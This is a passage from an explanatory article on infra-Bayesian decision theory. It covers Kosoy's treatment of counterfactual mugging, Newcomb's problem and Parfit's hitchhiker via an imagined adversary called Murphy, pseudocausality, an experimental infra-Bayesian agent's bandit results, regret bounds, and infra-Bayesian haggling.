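Kosoy did not expect the same method to work for counterfactual mugging. Suppose the predictor flips a fair coin each round. On heads it asks the agent for $100, and on tails it gives the agent $10,000 if the agent would have paid on heads. Always paying earns an average of 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950 a round, and never paying earns $0.

On a heads round, the agent sees that paying costs $100 and brings no benefit. On a tails round, it makes no choice, and whether it receives the money depends on what it would have done on heads. Suppose it pays half the time at random and the predictor gives with the same probability. Half the tails rounds then bring $10,000, and nothing the agent did or saw earlier in the round distinguishes them from the others. Kosoy's learner had models that linked observations to past acts and observations, so none of them included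 a rule about what it would have done. Even if the agent noticed that gifts became more common in periods when it paid more often, a predictor that rewarded past payments could produce the same pattern.

The visible, expiring commitments Kosoy proposed solve this problem. The agent commits before each toss, so it can observe that on tails it receives $10,000 if it committed to pay and nothing if it committed to refuse.

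*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*, a later post in the introductory series, qualifies Kosoy's claim by allowing hypotheses in which the predictor responds to the agent's whole policy. If the agent's prior includes the right hypothesis of this kind, the agent must pay to achieve low regret, even without a commitment device. The original claim still applies to an agent whose hypotheses involve only acts and observations.

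### Predictions chosen by an adversary

Such a hypothesis includes an imagined adversary, whom infra-Bayesian writers call Murphy. At the start of each round, Murphy predicts the agent's whole policy, and the round proceeds as if the prediction were right. If the agent acts against the prediction, the result is a logical contradiction, which counts as the best possible outcome for the agent. Murphy wants the agent to do badly, so he avoids predictions that it might contradict.

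If the agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem, Murphy predicts one-boxing, because the agent would suffer no loss if he wrongly predicted two-boxing. The agent then gets the million. If the agent takes both boxes, Murphy predicts that and the opaque box is empty. The agent therefore faces the same outcomes as with a perfect predictor, although it has no model of how anyone could predict it.

Murphy predicts correctly only if contradicting a false prediction gives the agent a low enough loss. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* assigns a contradiction zero loss, on a scale where the worst outcome has a loss of 1. In counterfactual mugging, an agent who pays has an average loss of 0.5 if the prediction is correct. If the prediction is false, the average loss is about 0.495, because the agent contradicts it on heads and misses the gift on tails. Murphy therefore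 predicts correctly, but the margin is narrow. The earlier *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* gives contradictions infinite reward, which deters false predictions more strongly but complicates the mathematics.

The earlier post also requires that changes to the agent's policy in the very distant future have little effect now. This allows a predictor that fills the box only if it expects one-boxing for the next 100 rounds, but not one that requires one-boxing forever, because then a change a million rounds away could empty the box today. Under this condition, an agent that knows exactly how its environment responds to its policy makes the same choices as an updateless agent.

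*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* describes the result as an approximation to functional decision theory that can run as code in a learning agent. This addresses part of the gap that Yudkowsky and Soares left open, because a hypothesis can now express how forecasts depend on the agent's policy. But an agent may not be able to find the right hypothesis. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* calls its survey of decision problems "cheating, in a sense", because it assumes that the agent already has the correct model.

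### When the agent cannot contradict a prediction

Murphy has a reason to predict correctly only if the agent has some chance of contradicting a false prediction. The corresponding condition on a problem is pseudocausality. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* defines a problem as pseudocausal if it has an optimal policy π* such that any policy whose possible histories are all consistent with π* is also optimal. The condition fails when a bad policy differs from the optimal one only in situations that never arise under the bad policy.

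The post proves that if a problem is pseudocausal, the best loss that can be guaranteed against Murphy converges to the loss of the best policy in the real problem as γ approaches 1. It also proves that policies that are optimal against Murphy in this limit are optimal in the real problem in the same limit.

Newcomb's problem, XOR blackmail and counterfactual mugging are all pseudocausal. Whether Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes is pseudocausal depends on what the predictor predicts. It is pseudocausal when the predictor leaves the second box empty only if it expects the agent to take both boxes on seeing it empty. The best policy is then to take one box if the second box is empty and both if it is full, which earns $1,001,000. An agent that would take both boxes on seeing the second one empty does see it empty, and then acts differently from the best policy.

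Now suppose the predictor fills the second box only if it expects the agent to take just that box on seeing it full. If Murphy predicts that the agent will take both, the box is empty, and the agent cannot show what it would have done with a full one. The agent can therefore guarantee only the $1,000 in the other box, whatever it would do on seeing the million. For this reason, Kosoy says that pseudocausality excludes this version unless the predictor sometimes makes mistakes.

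Parfit's hitchhiker with a perfect driver has the same structure. The optimal policy is to pay in town. A man who would refuse has only one possible history, in which the driver leaves him behind and he makes no choice. That history is consistent with a policy of paying, yet refusing is not optimal, so pseudocausality fails. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* describes such cases as ones where the agent has to make a good situation worse to make it possible at all. Here, paying makes the night in town slightly worse, but the driver only takes a man who would pay.

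A hitchhiker who pays does no better against Murphy than one who refuses. Murphy can predict that either man will refuse, and each then spends the night in the desert, so both policies guarantee only −100. The prediction is never tested, because a man left in the desert has no chance to pay. The man who planned to refuse once was stuck in a similar way, except that the experiment he never ran was a refusal. The real driver would carry a man who pays, but the hitchhiker has no reason under this theory to become one, and he can spend every night in the desert with zero regret under this hypothesis.

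#### What the driver's mistakes change

Suppose the driver always carries a man who will pay, but also carries a man who will refuse on 1% of days, by mistake. If Murphy wrongly predicts that a paying man will refuse, there is now a 1% chance each day that the man reaches town, pays and contradicts him. One contradiction cancels the losses of the whole run, so Murphy can risk only a limited number of false predictions. Applying the method of *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* to the hitchhiker's rewards gives these guaranteed averages per round:

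| Number of rounds | Always paying | Always refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −99 | −99 |
| 2 | −98.0 | −99 |
| 100 | −36.6 | −99 |
| 1,000 | −4.0 | −99 |
| 10,000 | −1.0 | −99 |

Paying is better when there are two or more rounds, and over a long run it guarantees almost as much as the real driver would give. A driver's mistakes make paying worthwhile for a man who plans against Murphy, whereas they harmed the man who valued single acts, because one free ride was enough to teach him to refuse.

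*Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors* reaches the same dividing line by logic alone. If the driver predicts perfectly, supposing that the hitchhiker reached town and refused to pay leads to a contradiction. If the driver mistakenly carries refusers 0.01% of the time, we can say how the hitchhiker would fare by refusing. But at that error rate, he needs about a hundred times as many rounds as in the table before paying guarantees −1.

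*Belief Functions and Decision Theory* offers two ways to handle a perfect predictor. In the first, a coin sometimes makes the agent do the opposite of what it intends, and the predictor knows how the coin will land. Suppose the hitchhiker intends to pay and Murphy predicts that he intends to refuse. On a day when the coin reverses his intention, the driver therefore expects him to pay and takes him to town. The coin then makes him refuse, but he had intended to pay, so Murphy's prediction was false. This restores the hitchhiker's chance of contradicting Murphy, but he spends some nights in the desert on other days when the coin reverses his intention.

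The second way treats the missing situation as possible, with a probability smaller than any positive number. Since a contradiction brings infinite reward, Murphy avoids even this risk, and the hitchhiker pays. This calculation gives the right answer if the hitchhiker already has the correct hypothesis, but he will never experience the situation and so cannot learn from it. Kosoy has suggested that such variants might be contrived. Another version of the theory also relaxes pseudocausality, but Kosoy had not described how an agent would learn under it.

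### A working agent

Aryal and colleagues built what they present as the first infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. It handles problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state. To keep the calculations manageable, it stores only the extreme members of each hypothesis, since the worst case always occurs at one of them. Given a hypothesis with a single member, it made exactly the same choices as an ordinary Bayesian agent in four bandit problems.

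In their Newcomb test, the agent compared a range of probabilities of one-boxing and chose the best one at every level of predictor accuracy, switching from two boxes to one when accuracy was above 0.55. But the agent was given the rules and learned nothing, and any agent that compared whole policies under those rules would have made the same choices.

In another test, past rewards are no guide to the future. In each round an unknown process sets the chance of a reward between 0.3 and 0.7 for one arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the other. The agent plans for the worst case, so it always pulls the second arm, whose chance of a reward is never below 0.4. It would keep doing so even if the first arm paid better for a long time, because that arm might get worse once the agent switched to it. A Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would choose the same arm, but Bayesian agents with other priors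 might not.

The agent did learn in a third test, the trap bandit. One of two arms pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent has to find out which is which. In a safe world there is nothing more to it. In a risky world, the better-paying arm also has a small chance of costing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent used ordinary probabilities for which arm was better but assigned none to whether the world was risky. Aryal and colleagues compared it with Bayesian agents that always took the arm with the highest expected reward:

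| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Its prior probability of a risky world | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 99% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 1% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian | 1% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than a Bayesian with a badly wrong prior, but only as well as one with the right prior. Thompson sampling hardly helped the Bayesian with the wrong prior, whose median regret was still 595.2. When almost all worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution gave it about a hundred times the Bayesian's regret. Judging from the figures, it seems to have avoided the better arm in nearly every round and so gathered almost no evidence that the arm was safe. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that their regret bounds still grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

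The trap bandit has no predictor, and the Newcomb test has nothing for the agent to learn. An infra-Bayesian agent that learns about a predictor from experience therefore remains a theoretical proposal.

### Proven bounds on regret

The theory has proven regret bounds, but they use a more modest standard than ordinary bandit regret. In Kosoy's imprecise bandits, each arm has a fixed set of possible distributions that the learner does not know. In every round, the learner picks an arm and an adversary picks a distribution from that arm's set. Regret is the shortfall from what the best arm guarantees, rather than from what it would actually have earned. Kosoy proved upper bounds on this regret for certain classes of hypotheses that resemble linear bandits.

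Suppose that always paying guarantees the hitchhiker a ride on 90% of days and that no other policy guarantees more. If he pays and averages −10.9, he has no regret, even if the driver would have carried him for nothing.

Appel and Kosoy (2025) extended the approach to a wider range of problems, including reinforcement learning with a finite number of states. The adversary may respond to all earlier events, but its choice must stay within the set that the true hypothesis allows. Their upper and lower bounds on regret do not match, but they are close enough to determine which families of hypotheses an agent can learn with regret that grows as the number of rounds raised to a power below 1. They do not address how much computation this learning would need.

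These results do not solve the problem of a driver who never forgives. After one refusal to pay, this driver leaves the man behind whatever the man does, so a set that covers all the driver's possible responses to paying must include leaving the man in the desert for the night. Paying then guarantees only −100 in this framework, and a man who has already refused once has no regret. A model with a separate state for "the driver has barred me" would be more informative, but it would contain a trap, which makes the family of hypotheses unlearnable.

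### Haggling between learners

If the driver is also a learner, the driver and the hitchhiker each try to predict an agent about as complex as themselves. Worst-case guarantees alone do not ensure that they reach a good outcome. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, for example, an infra-Bayesian agent that knows only the rules can guarantee itself the payoff of mutual defection, and endless defection is one of the many equilibria that the folk theorem allows.

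Kosoy's proposal for doing better is infra-Bayesian haggling. Each agent has a finite list of hypotheses about how the other behaves, and proceeds as follows:

1. It discards every hypothesis that its experience contradicts.
2. Among the rest, it finds those that promise it the most, and picks one of them at random according to its prior.
3. It follows the best policy under that hypothesis until the other agent's behaviour contradicts it, and then starts again.

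Suppose mutual cooperation earns each player 2, mutual defection earns each 1, and a lone defector earns 3 while the other player earns nothing. Both agents start with the hypothesis with the highest payoff, that the other will cooperate while they defect. Both defect, so both hypotheses turn out to be false. They then try slightly less ambitious hypotheses, lowering their demands until both can get what they expect. If they lower their demands at about the same rate, they may settle on mutual cooperation. If one lowers its demands much sooner, it may end up with 1 per round while the other gets up to 2.5.

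Part of this has a written proof. As γ approaches 1, an agent following the procedure earns at least what any true hypothesis on its list guarantees. The proof covers hypotheses that specify which acts are possible without giving probabilities. It also assumes that the agent can always return to the starting state, which excludes an opponent who punishes a single defection forever.

There is also a conjecture that two such agents usually reach an outcome that neither could improve without making the other worse off. The informal argument for it relies on hypotheses that work like passwords, in which the other agent starts cooperating after a particular sequence of moves. If both agents try enough passwords of different lengths, they should eventually finish one at the same moment and begin to cooperate. Kosoy claimed the result under assumptions about the algorithm and the priors that are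 not yet fully understood, but had not written out a rigorous proof. Kosoy also concedes that the agents do not seem to learn how the other thinks, and instead keep trying things until something works.
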